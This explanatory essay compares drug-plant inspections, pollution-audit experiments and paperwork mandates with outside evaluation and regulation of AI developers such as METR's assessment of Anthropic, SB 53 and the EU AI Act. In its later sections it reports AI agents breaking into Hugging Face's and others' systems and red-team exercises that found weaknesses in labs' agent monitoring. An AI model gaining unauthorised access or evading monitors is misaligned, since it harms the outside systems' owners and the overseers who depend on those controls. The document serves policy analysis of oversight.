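A drug inspector can't read a plant's whole archive, so inspectors usually pick a few claims and trace each one back as far as possible. The 98.6% in the tablet example traces back to the stored peak and the weighing slip. If they give the same figure, the plant's records are consistent, but someone who had invented the test would have made them consistent too. The inspector therefore looks next for records that the report's author did not prepare.

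### Following one number back

The balance and the instrument have separate logs. If the balance log records the weighing at 15:10 and the instrument log records the injection starting at 14:02, the analyst can't have injected the sample that the slip describes. Pharmaguideline (2015), a trade site, lists such mismatches among the signs that lead the FDA to conclude that nobody ran the test. It also describes analysts who copy the electronic file from the previous batch and rename it. An inspector can catch this by comparing batches, because two real injections almost never give the same peak area to the last digit.

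Purchase records provide another check. Suppose a laboratory reports 400 assays in a year, each using 50 mg of a reference powder. It should have used 20 grams. If the supplier's invoices total 5 grams and the laboratory had no old stock, it ran at most 100 assays. Bins can instead show what somebody decided not to keep, as inspectors found at Semler and Intas.

Inspectors also talk to staff away from their managers. In a warning letter to Nanjing Pharmaceutical Factory, quoted by Redica Systems, the FDA described an operator who had made a tool to scrape entries off batch records and replace them. A quality manager told the inspectors that management had known about the practice since 2007. Inspectors who read only the records might have missed neatly scraped entries, and would not have learned that management knew about them.

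An inspector can detect false results by tracing a small sample. If one result in 20 is false, an inspector who traces 20 results at random has a 64% chance of picking at least one false one. According to RAPS (2020), an inspector who finds unreliable data behind a new drug application can extend the inspection to products already on sale. The FDA can also invoke its Application Integrity Policy and stop reviewing a company's applications until the company has shown which of its data are sound.

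Inspections and penalties don't work if inspectors read only the printouts. Spectroscopy (2023) recounts that FDA teams inspected Able Laboratories seven times before approving its products and found no compliance problems, because they read only paper records. After a whistleblower came forward, four inspectors spent two months there and used the software's audit trail. The FDA then rewrote its instructions for preapproval inspections, effective 2012, and made auditing the raw data one of three standing objectives. The latest revision, FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), took effect on August 10. GMP Insiders' *FDA Rewrites Its Preapproval Inspection Playbook* reports that the data audit is still mandatory on every preapproval inspection, and that investigators must compare chromatograms and notebooks with the summary the company filed.

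### Twelve weeks' notice

An inspector's trace is less likely to succeed if the plant has had time to prepare. Ranbaxy's managers had almost three months to prepare for the 2006 inspection. That was not unusual, since foreign plants have had up to 12 weeks' notice while most American plants had none, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* notes that US law did not require advance notice.

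On May 6, 2025, the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad, building on a pilot in India and China. In support, it said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though the foreign companies had been warned in advance. The agency also promised clearer rules on investigators refusing hotels and cars from the companies they inspect.

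That comparison shows that notice does not let foreign plants hide everything, but it gives little indication of how much they can hide. The statement covers food factories as well as drug plants and gives no underlying rates. The FDA makes about 3,000 foreign inspections a year and 12,000 domestic ones. If it reserves the expensive foreign trips for plants it already suspects, foreign plants will look worse whether or not anyone warns them. The gap might also reflect real differences in quality. To isolate the effect of notice, the agency would have to choose at random which of several similar plants in one country to warn.

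*Bottle of Lies* (2019), Katherine Eban's book on generic drugs, describes an earlier pilot that came somewhat closer. In 2014, FDA investigators in India began arriving with little or no notice, and the share of inspections that ended in the agency's most serious rating rose by almost 60%. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and the FDA was growing more suspicious of Indian laboratories over the same period, so surprise probably explains only part of the rise.

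Surprise has a cost too. The FDA still announces some domestic inspections so that the right people and records will be there.

### Familiar inspectors and paid auditors

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, followed inspections and recalls in the American medical device industry over seven years. Bad inspection results reliably predicted later recalls when the investigator was new to the plant, but became unreliable predictors as the same investigator kept returning. Compared with the period after an investigator's first visit, the hazard of a recall (roughly, its rate at any given moment) was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third. If a plant had a 10% chance of a recall in a year after the first visit, it would have about a 15% chance after the third.

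The likely explanation is that investigators look less hard once they know the staff and the building. The study is observational, though, so it can't rule out that investigators return more often to plants that are getting worse for other reasons. It also covers devices, not drugs. Ball and colleagues recommend rotating investigators, which is easy enough to be worth doing on this evidence.

Rotating inspectors is not enough if the inspected company pays them. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where a court had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors since 1996. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants could buy an audit for the equivalent of $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

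Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half of the plants stayed in the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
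- Independent engineers remeasured 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely they had matched the engineers.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings sat just below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same season and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result does not depend on having recruited more honest auditors.

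The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. Better auditing might have achieved little if the regulator had ignored the results.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it couldn't measure how much each one contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect of its own. According to 3ie, which supported the evaluation, the regulator has since adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in a scheme dated January 2015.

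Illinois's system for AI is closer to the old Gujarat system. Each large developer hires its own auditor, and the law does not provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that the audited company pays for most outside audits of algorithms today. Gujarat doesn't prove that these audits will be false, because they produce opinions on a company's safety procedures rather than smokestack readings that a second engineer can take again a week later. But that difference would also make a lenient opinion harder to catch. The nearest equivalent of a recheck would be for a second team to rescore, from the saved transcripts, a random sample of the evaluations an auditor had accepted.

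### One survey result, followed back

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report summarised a survey of how staff used its model, and counted one missing answer as a "no". How far a reader could trace the sentence that summarised the survey would depend on their access to the underlying records.

| Check | Public reader | Reviewer of the document | Assessor inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the count right? | Only whether the published figures add up | The results behind the summary, if the company shares them | The survey software's own export, including blank answers |
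| Whom did the company ask? | Whatever the report states | Whatever the company answers when asked | The list of invitations, the refusals and any earlier surveys |
| Were the answers accurate? | Almost nothing | Comparison with the reviewer's own tests | Private interviews, and logs of the work the model did |

A public reader could have checked almost nothing, because Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it had not published. METR (2026) noted in its updated review of the report that this evidence included the survey, internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR found the miscounted answer as a reviewer with access to some non-public material. Such a reviewer can also learn more by asking questions. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, it received both redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence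 in writing and in conversation, although Anthropic supplied every answer. As a result of these exchanges, both the report and METR's review went through several revisions.

The bottom row of the table matters most here, because an accurately recorded poll is still poor evidence if the opinions in it are mistaken. By October 2026, METR had people working with Anthropic's researchers and could compare several kinds of evidence. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that Anthropic's model development had sped up by a factor of about two. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still wait days for a training run. Someone with only the poll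 results could not have known how large the difference was.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's assessment of the pace of research is the deepest outside inspection of an AI developer's records that has produced a public report. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work took about 28 person-weeks, not far below the roughly 35 that the FDA's four inspectors spent at Able.

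METR saw a lot of material, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its list, which includes metrics from several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. METR also neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. It worked from records and interviews, like a drug inspector who reviews a company's files without repeating its assays.

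Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens by disclosing that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers go faster.

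This is a respectable reason, and arguably a safety reason as well as a commercial one. Drug makers also have trade secrets, and the FDA redacts them when it releases inspection reports. But the FDA has read what it redacts and can ban a product because of it, whereas METR can only publish its opinion of the material it read and Anthropic redacted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which the public gets a redacted report and the full one goes to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena the full report, which would give the evidence to a body with the power to act on it, but Congress might not keep it secret.

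Anthropic could also decline requests. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason. However, a drug company that limits an inspection gives the FDA grounds for action whatever its reason, while METR could only disclose what had happened.

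### How independent METR is

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment and has a general policy of refusing money from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free computing credit from them. It disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. METR's disclosure shows why, but the field is so small that such a rule would exclude many of the people who understand the evidence.

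METR also depends, less obviously, on companies for access. It warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect what companies let it see in future. *Who Audits Whom* grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is a company reviewing itself, the middle grade is an outside organisation that the company pays, and the top grade is one that another party appoints and pays and that has an enforceable right of access. METR is above the middle grade on money, but it falls short of the top grade because Anthropic can end the arrangement.

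Not all of METR's work is this thorough, even at the same company. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) assessed the model's research ability mainly from information Anthropic provided: a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before it went into the system card, although METR approved the final text. A reader who saw only that an independent evaluator had assessed the model might assume the assessment was much more like the autumn's work.

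The free credit brings back the problem of shared blind spots, because METR used most of it to analyse data. *Who Audits Whom* treats this as a question of how strongly the two checkers' misses are correlated. If the company misses a given fault with probability *p*, the auditor misses it with the same probability, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then both miss it with probability

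p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each miss a fault 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both miss it 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time, and if they always make the same errors, the second checker adds nothing. Nobody has measured this correlation for METR's work, in which people designed the analysis and drew the conclusions. But the more of the reading an assessor hands to the company's own model, the less independent its check is, even though the assessor is a separate organisation.

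### Evaluators who stay

In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), although Anthropic can still require some redactions. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

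Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of arrangement in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Most outside tests have used the same kind of access to a model that customers have, which doesn't show whether the developer's monitoring works or who reads its alerts. Two short trials in 2026 went further. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In the summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

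METR and Redwood also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents during a separate three-week exercise. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. A drug inspector would normally go back to check that the problems had been fixed.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators should see what a company's own risk assessors see, and the company should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. The company should have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator should keep editorial control so that the company can't remove material just because it is unflattering. These terms are stricter than those of METR's autumn assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything that was not already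 public. Serious concerns that the company doesn't resolve would go to its board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

Permanent evaluators largely solve the problem of notice, since a company can't prepare for a visit from someone who is there every day, but they make the problem of familiarity worse. Six people who work alongside Anthropic's researchers for two years will know much more than a visitor, but Ball and colleagues' results suggest that they may also come to overlook more. An evaluation organisation could stay in the building but rotate its staff. That will be hard while there are so few qualified evaluators, and each new arrival would work more slowly at first.

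California may turn the practice into law through AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would lower the law's threshold for covering a model from 10^26 to 10^25 computing operations, and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general is a sponsor. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill and expects its technical problems to be fixed. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) also describes independent auditors stationed inside the companies.

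A bill can change a great deal before it becomes law. The Gujarat evidence suggests that the most important clauses are those on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, and whether the developer can replace an evaluator it dislikes. A law that required embedded evaluators but let each company pick and dismiss its own would improve access without changing the evaluators' main incentive, which is to please the company that hires them.

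### Import bans and their exemptions

The FDA's strongest measure against a foreign plant is an import ban, which it can impose quickly and without a trial. US law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker broke the manufacturing rules, even if the drug itself is perfect, and it lets the agency turn away shipments that appear to come from such a plant. An inspector who finds shredded records therefore doesn't have to prove that any of the drugs were defective. The ban generally lasts until the plant satisfies the FDA that it has fixed the problem, so it costs the plant more the longer that takes and the more the plant sells in the US.

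The FDA can seek a consent decree, a settlement that a judge enforces, against companies within reach of an American court. Ranbaxy signed one in 2012. The biotechnology company Genzyme agreed to another after a virus contaminated its Boston plant in 2009. Genzyme gave up $175 million in profits and accepted outside supervision and a timetable for repairs. But the plant kept making drugs under the decree because patients with rare inherited diseases depended on them.

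The FDA faces the same problem with import bans, and its exemption for some of Intas's cancer drugs was one of many. ProPublica reported in 2025 that since 2013 the FDA had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans on more than 20 factories. The agency usually asked for extra testing under outside supervision before the products were released.

Such exemptions are often right. A cancer patient may be better off with cisplatin that comes from a plant with unreliable records but has passed an extra test than with no cisplatin. But exemptions weaken the deterrent most for the companies whose failures matter most, because a company that makes half of a country's supply knows that the regulator can't easily close its plant. The remedy is a second supplier rather than a change to record-keeping. AI regulators could face a similar problem. The European Commission can order a developer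 to restrict or withdraw a model, but if hospitals and banks have built their systems on that model, the order will hurt them as well.

### Fines for AI developers

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can bring the case. A developer can violate the law by failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or not following its own framework. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose them for breaking the substantive rules or for supplying incomplete or misleading information in response to its document requests.

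For a developer with annual revenue of 20 billion, in dollars or euros, the maximum European fine is 600 million. The Californian maximum for one violation is $1 million, about 26 minutes of revenue. A prosecutor might find several violations in one incident, and a public lawsuit could drive away customers worth more than the fine. Still, the risk of a $1 million fine would hardly affect the developer's decision whether to delay a launch by a week for more tests.

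Neither California nor the Commission appears to have announced a fine under these rules by early December 2026. The clearest sign of activity is the AI Office's formal requests for information in August. These have some force even before any finding of a breach, because a false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework then required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that combined high cyber ability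 with the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its evidence suggested that this model lacked the second ability, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's staff may well have intended the narrower reading, but OpenAI wrote the sentence, benefited from its ambiguity and explained it only when the model was ready. A drug company in this position would have to produce the approved protocol and show that it specified this reading before the test. A dated internal memo would serve much the same purpose for OpenAI. Without one, the attorney general could borrow a rule that courts often apply to contracts and interpret an unclear clause against whoever drafted it, which would give developers a good reason to write clearly.

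### Incidents below the threshold

The most serious AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, fell outside SB 53's reporting duty. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet the threshold. The law defines a critical safety incident in four ways. Two require death or bodily injury, one from stolen model weights and the other from loss of control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth could have applied, and it leaves a lot to judgement.

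American drug manufacturers must tell the FDA within three working days if a batch already on the market fails its specification, whether or not anyone has fallen ill. These near misses are far more common than disasters, and regulators learn more from them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A duty to report any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system would have covered the Hugging Face incident and the four at Anthropic, and would require no judgement about catastrophe.

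### Protecting the person who knows

Whistleblowers exposed what inspectors had missed at both Able and Ranbaxy. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

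These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices that a flag has switched off logging may have a different job, and the contractors on the platforms where this happened at Anthropic are not employees. California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law. It won't help much when the conduct is alarming but legal, as a company's failure to read its own logs may be.

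The larger difference from the drug industry is in financial rewards for whistleblowers. Thakur received his large reward because American law gives people who expose fraud against government programmes a share of the money recovered, and those programmes had bought Ranbaxy's drugs. SB 53 offers no reward. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would be at most $300,000, a small sum for a senior AI researcher who may be risking a career and a large shareholding. In the EU, the general directive protecting whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it offers no reward either.

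### The price of looking

Anthropic searched its own transcripts, found four break-ins and published them. If regulators punish companies for the faults they disclose, companies may search for them less.

Suppose a fault carries a fine of $10 million and a regulator has a 5% chance of discovering it unaided (both numbers are invented). A company that has the fault and doesn't look for it faces an expected fine of 5% of $10 million, or $500,000. If it looks, finds the fault and has to report it, it pays the full $10 million, 20 times as much. Raising the fine doesn't change this ratio. The company may still look, because it wants to fix its product or because its staff would object if it didn't, but the fine discourages it from looking.

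The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the standard answer in 1994. If a company reports its own violation, the regulator fines it slightly less than it would expect to pay by keeping quiet, which here means just under $500,000. Reporting is then cheaper than silence, but breaking the rule costs about as much as before, so deterrence hardly weakens. Their model assumes that the company already knows about the violation. A company that has not yet looked for violations must also pay for the search, so the regulator has to offer a larger discount or penalise the failure to look.

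American regulators have for decades reduced penalties for those who report their own violations. The Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own regular audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify, and the agency can still take back any profit the company made from the violation. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA runs the system because pilots would be less willing to report to the agency that can suspend their licences.

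SB 53 ties penalties to the severity of the violation and does not provide for lower ones when a company reports itself. The EU act requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of an infringement and any commitments under the code of practice, which allows leniency but doesn't guarantee it. A company's lawyers therefore can't rely on leniency when an engineer asks for permission to search 481 million transcripts.

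Leniency has to be conditional, or a company could knowingly break a rule and report itself only once an inspection seemed likely. The conditions also need to distinguish between a fault and its concealment. Under a sensible policy, Anthropic would be fined little or nothing for the filters that were off for eleven months, because it found the gap, counted the exchanges and published the result. A developer that had deleted the transcripts would be fined more than for the fault alone. A developer that had kept its transcripts but never read them would get no reduction when somebody else discovered the break-in, since it had the evidence all along.

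## What outcome studies say about mandated paperwork

Most attempts to measure whether documentation prevents harm rely on recorded incidents, which can rise with better documentation even as harm falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant has 100 faults a year and staff notice and record 20 of them. A new record-keeping rule cuts the faults to 60, but staff now notice half of them, so they record 30. Recorded faults rise by 50% even though actual faults fall by 40%. Similarly, a developer that kept no transcripts would look safer on a chart of reported incidents than one that searched its transcripts and published what it found.

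Companies with thorough documents also differ from other companies in ways besides their documents. The US government sued Louisiana Pacific, a wood-products company, over unlawful air pollution. The company then introduced an environmental management system, which is a written set of goals, duties, audits and reports, and one of its plants later found a way to recycle its wood chips. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) points out that the lawsuit may have caused both the paperwork and the improvement.

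The Gujarat experiment avoided both problems through random assignment and repeated measurements, but hardly any study of documentation has used either. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* adds that most firms had some kind of management system before a rule required one, so the rule's effect is limited to the changes it caused. An offshore drilling company that had written safety plans for British regulators for years might change very little when American regulators asked for them too.

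### Pollution plans in fourteen states

The best evidence that a planning duty can reduce harm comes from American laws on toxic chemicals. Massachusetts passed one in 1989, after residents of Woburn blamed contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia. Campaigners wanted to ban some chemicals, and industry agreed to a planning law instead. Each plant had to trace toxic chemicals through its operations, write a plan for using less of them, have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, and report to the state. The law did not require the plant to follow its plan or meet any target, so it is close to a pure test of mandated paperwork.

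Fourteen states adopted such laws. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in toxic releases in those states with changes elsewhere. Plants under the laws cut their releases by 30% more than other plants, according to Stavins and Miller in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the grant behind the research. They were also more likely to change their processes to create less waste. This is evidence that plants changed their conduct as well as lowering their releases, even though a company could have complied with the law by filing a plan and ignoring it.

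States that pass such laws may also have more environmentally minded voters or stricter inspectors. The analysis adjusted for such differences, but it could only include those that had been measured. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a later working paper, linked the state programmes to releases that were only about 12% lower.

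The benefit also seems to have faded after some years. The National Academies cite Bennear among the evidence that the effects of planning rules are hard to sustain, because for some firms the planning becomes a paperwork exercise. Plants may have found the easy savings, such as fixing a leaking valve or reusing a solvent, in their first plan and nothing new by the fifth. Or plants in other states may have caught up, in which case the early plans did lasting good and the later ones did little. If the plants ran out of easy savings, the state could ask for plans less often, but if managers stopped trying, it would need to check the plans more closely.

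Plants reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used in amounts above a threshold. Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds of each of two chemicals. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has dropped just below the threshold. Its reported total falls from 1,000 pounds to 495. If it still releases the second chemical at nearly the old rate, its true total is between about 970 and 995 pounds.

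In Massachusetts, up to 40% of the reported decline may have come from plants dropping below the threshold in this way. Ranking plants by their releases could also put 45% of them in the wrong quarter of the ranking. This doesn't invalidate Bennear's result, because similar thresholds applied in every state, and an error that affects both groups equally drops out of the comparison. It would inflate the result only if the planning laws made plants more likely to drop below the threshold. Bennear therefore also checked whether regulated plants reported fewer chemicals.

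Requiring companies to publish figures may do less than requiring them to make a plan. In the chlorine industry, Stavins and Miller found that companies required to report their releases publicly were no more likely to adopt cleaner technology or close older plants. The finding covers only one industry, whose equipment is expensive to replace.

Their theory of when planning works is more useful for AI. They argue that a planning rule is most effective where planning naturally leads to lower risk. A manager who traces a solvent through a factory may find that the company is paying for material it throws away, so the plan suggests a change that saves money. A dangerous-capability evaluation rarely saves money.

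### Certified management systems

ISO 9001 is an international standard for quality management. To be certified, a company must document how it works, keep records and have an outside auditor check that its practice matches its documents. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared Californian companies that adopted the standard with similar companies that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. The working-paper version reports that surviving adopters also grew faster in sales, employment and payroll.

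Not all of this can be credited to the certificate, because a company that expects to close next year doesn't spend money on certification, and one that has just won a large customer may need the certificate to keep it. Matching companies on size, industry and past growth doesn't account for what their managers knew about the future. The results on safety were much weaker than those on survival. Adopters were somewhat more likely to have a year without an injury that qualified for workers' compensation, but the total cost of injuries did not clearly change.

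Research on environmental management systems is also mixed. According to Coglianese and Nash, American car assembly plants with such systems released no less pollution than plants without them. British sites with them had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions than similar sites without them, but they kept better records and trained more of their workers. The systems improved the things an auditor looks at, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling would predict.

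Coglianese and Nash judged that the weight of the evidence on environmental management systems was increasingly favourable. Managers in Pennsylvania and Mexico reported that their plants had improved, but this is weak evidence because they had chosen the systems. Studies that used emissions data also found modest gains. For example, American sites certified to the environmental standard ISO 14001 tended to cut harmful air emissions more than uncertified ones. But nearly all of these systems were voluntary. If managers who care about pollution get more out of a management system, a law that extends it to managers who don't care will achieve less than these studies suggest.

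### The surgical checklist

More outcome research exists on the surgical checklist than on any other safety document. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the team goes through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the count of sponges.

Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, introduced a checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Complications fell from 11.0% of patients to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. Staff also carried out a set of six basic safety steps in full for 57% of patients, up from 34%. Governments and hospitals adopted the checklist quickly, and Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks.

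Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with three months afterwards, covering more than 215,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both differences.

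| Place | Comparison | Deaths | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cities | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 1.5% to 0.8% | No separate control group |
| Ontario | About 109,000 operations before, 106,000 after | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | Short periods; hospitals reported their own use |
| Scotland | All hospital admissions, 2000 to 2014 | 36.6% relative fall | Introduced as part of a wider safety programme |
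| Norway, two hospitals | Surgical units adopted it in random order | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | Too small to settle the effect on deaths |
| Brazil, one cardiac hospital | Past patients' records | 62% lower | Other differences between the patients or periods |

The Ontario result is weaker evidence of failure than it first appears. A fall of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 64 fewer deaths in 106,000 operations, a worthwhile benefit from a one-page checklist. The margin of error ran from about 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher, so the study is compatible with a useful effect. But it rules out anything like the halving in the first study, which would have prevented about 350 deaths. Ontario's hospitals were also safer to begin with, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent.

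The other studies don't settle the matter. In the Scottish study, described in the systematic review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, deaths among non-surgical patients did not fall in the same way. That makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation, but other parts of the safety programme could still have helped surgical patients. The Brazilian figure comes from *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, which also mentions an Italian study with 27% fewer deaths at 90 days but no difference at 30 days. In the Norwegian trial, which has the strongest design of these, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

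*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, shows how easily a hospital could find the result it wanted. One American study of 6,935 patients found almost no change in deaths or in surgical infections overall. Infections fell from 24.1% to 11.5% among colorectal patients, but they rose, though not significantly, in four of the seven specialties the study reported. A hospital that published only the colorectal result would have reported a success, for the same reason that heart researchers reported more successes before they had to name their primary outcome.

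Defenders of the checklist replied that Ontario's staff had filled in the form without carrying out the checks. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial alongside the study that this was the likely reason for its result. The same explanation could excuse the failure of any checklist, so it needs evidence, and other researchers have tested it by observing operations. At a children's hospital in Texas, the records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision checks in every operation, but observers of 142 operations found that teams had carried out, on average, about 4 of the 13 checks.

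If the same thing happened in Ontario, the two main studies answer different questions. Haynes and colleagues studied volunteer hospitals that learned to do the checks while researchers collected data on site, whereas Urbach and colleagues studied hospitals that the government required to report that they had done the checks. A legislator considering a mandate should give more weight to Urbach's study, because box-ticking is part of what a mandate produces.

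Validation documents are less directly involved in the work than checklists are. A surgical team reads a checklist aloud with the patient on the table, so reading it can help someone notice that they are about to operate on the wrong leg. A system card isn't used during the test, so any benefit has to come from people knowing beforehand that someone will have to write it.

### Drug plants between inspections

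No one has compared drug plants that document their work with drug plants that don't. Every plant that sells drugs in the United States must keep records, so there is no group without records to compare them with. The closest studies are about inspections and where a drug comes from.

Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012), in *Decay, shock, and renewal*, used the results of repeated FDA inspections to see what happens to a plant's routines over time. They found that adherence to quality routines tends to decay, that the decay is widespread, and that an FDA inspection halts it. Plants also differ greatly in how fast it happens. The Illinois News Bureau gives Anand's explanation, which is that people gradually stop following the steps and the product becomes less consistent. (In *Erratum*, the researchers later corrected the sign of one estimate, on how a plant's previous inspection result affects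 the rate of decay.)

All of these plants had written procedures throughout, so the study suggests that written procedures alone don't keep a plant compliant, and that outside inspections help. But the study measured decay by FDA inspectors' findings, many of which concern records. A plant whose paperwork got worse while its tablets stayed the same would count as decaying. The FDA also doesn't choose its inspection dates at random. If it returns sooner to plants it considers risky, short gaps between inspections will be associated with bad results, which would make decay look slower than it is.

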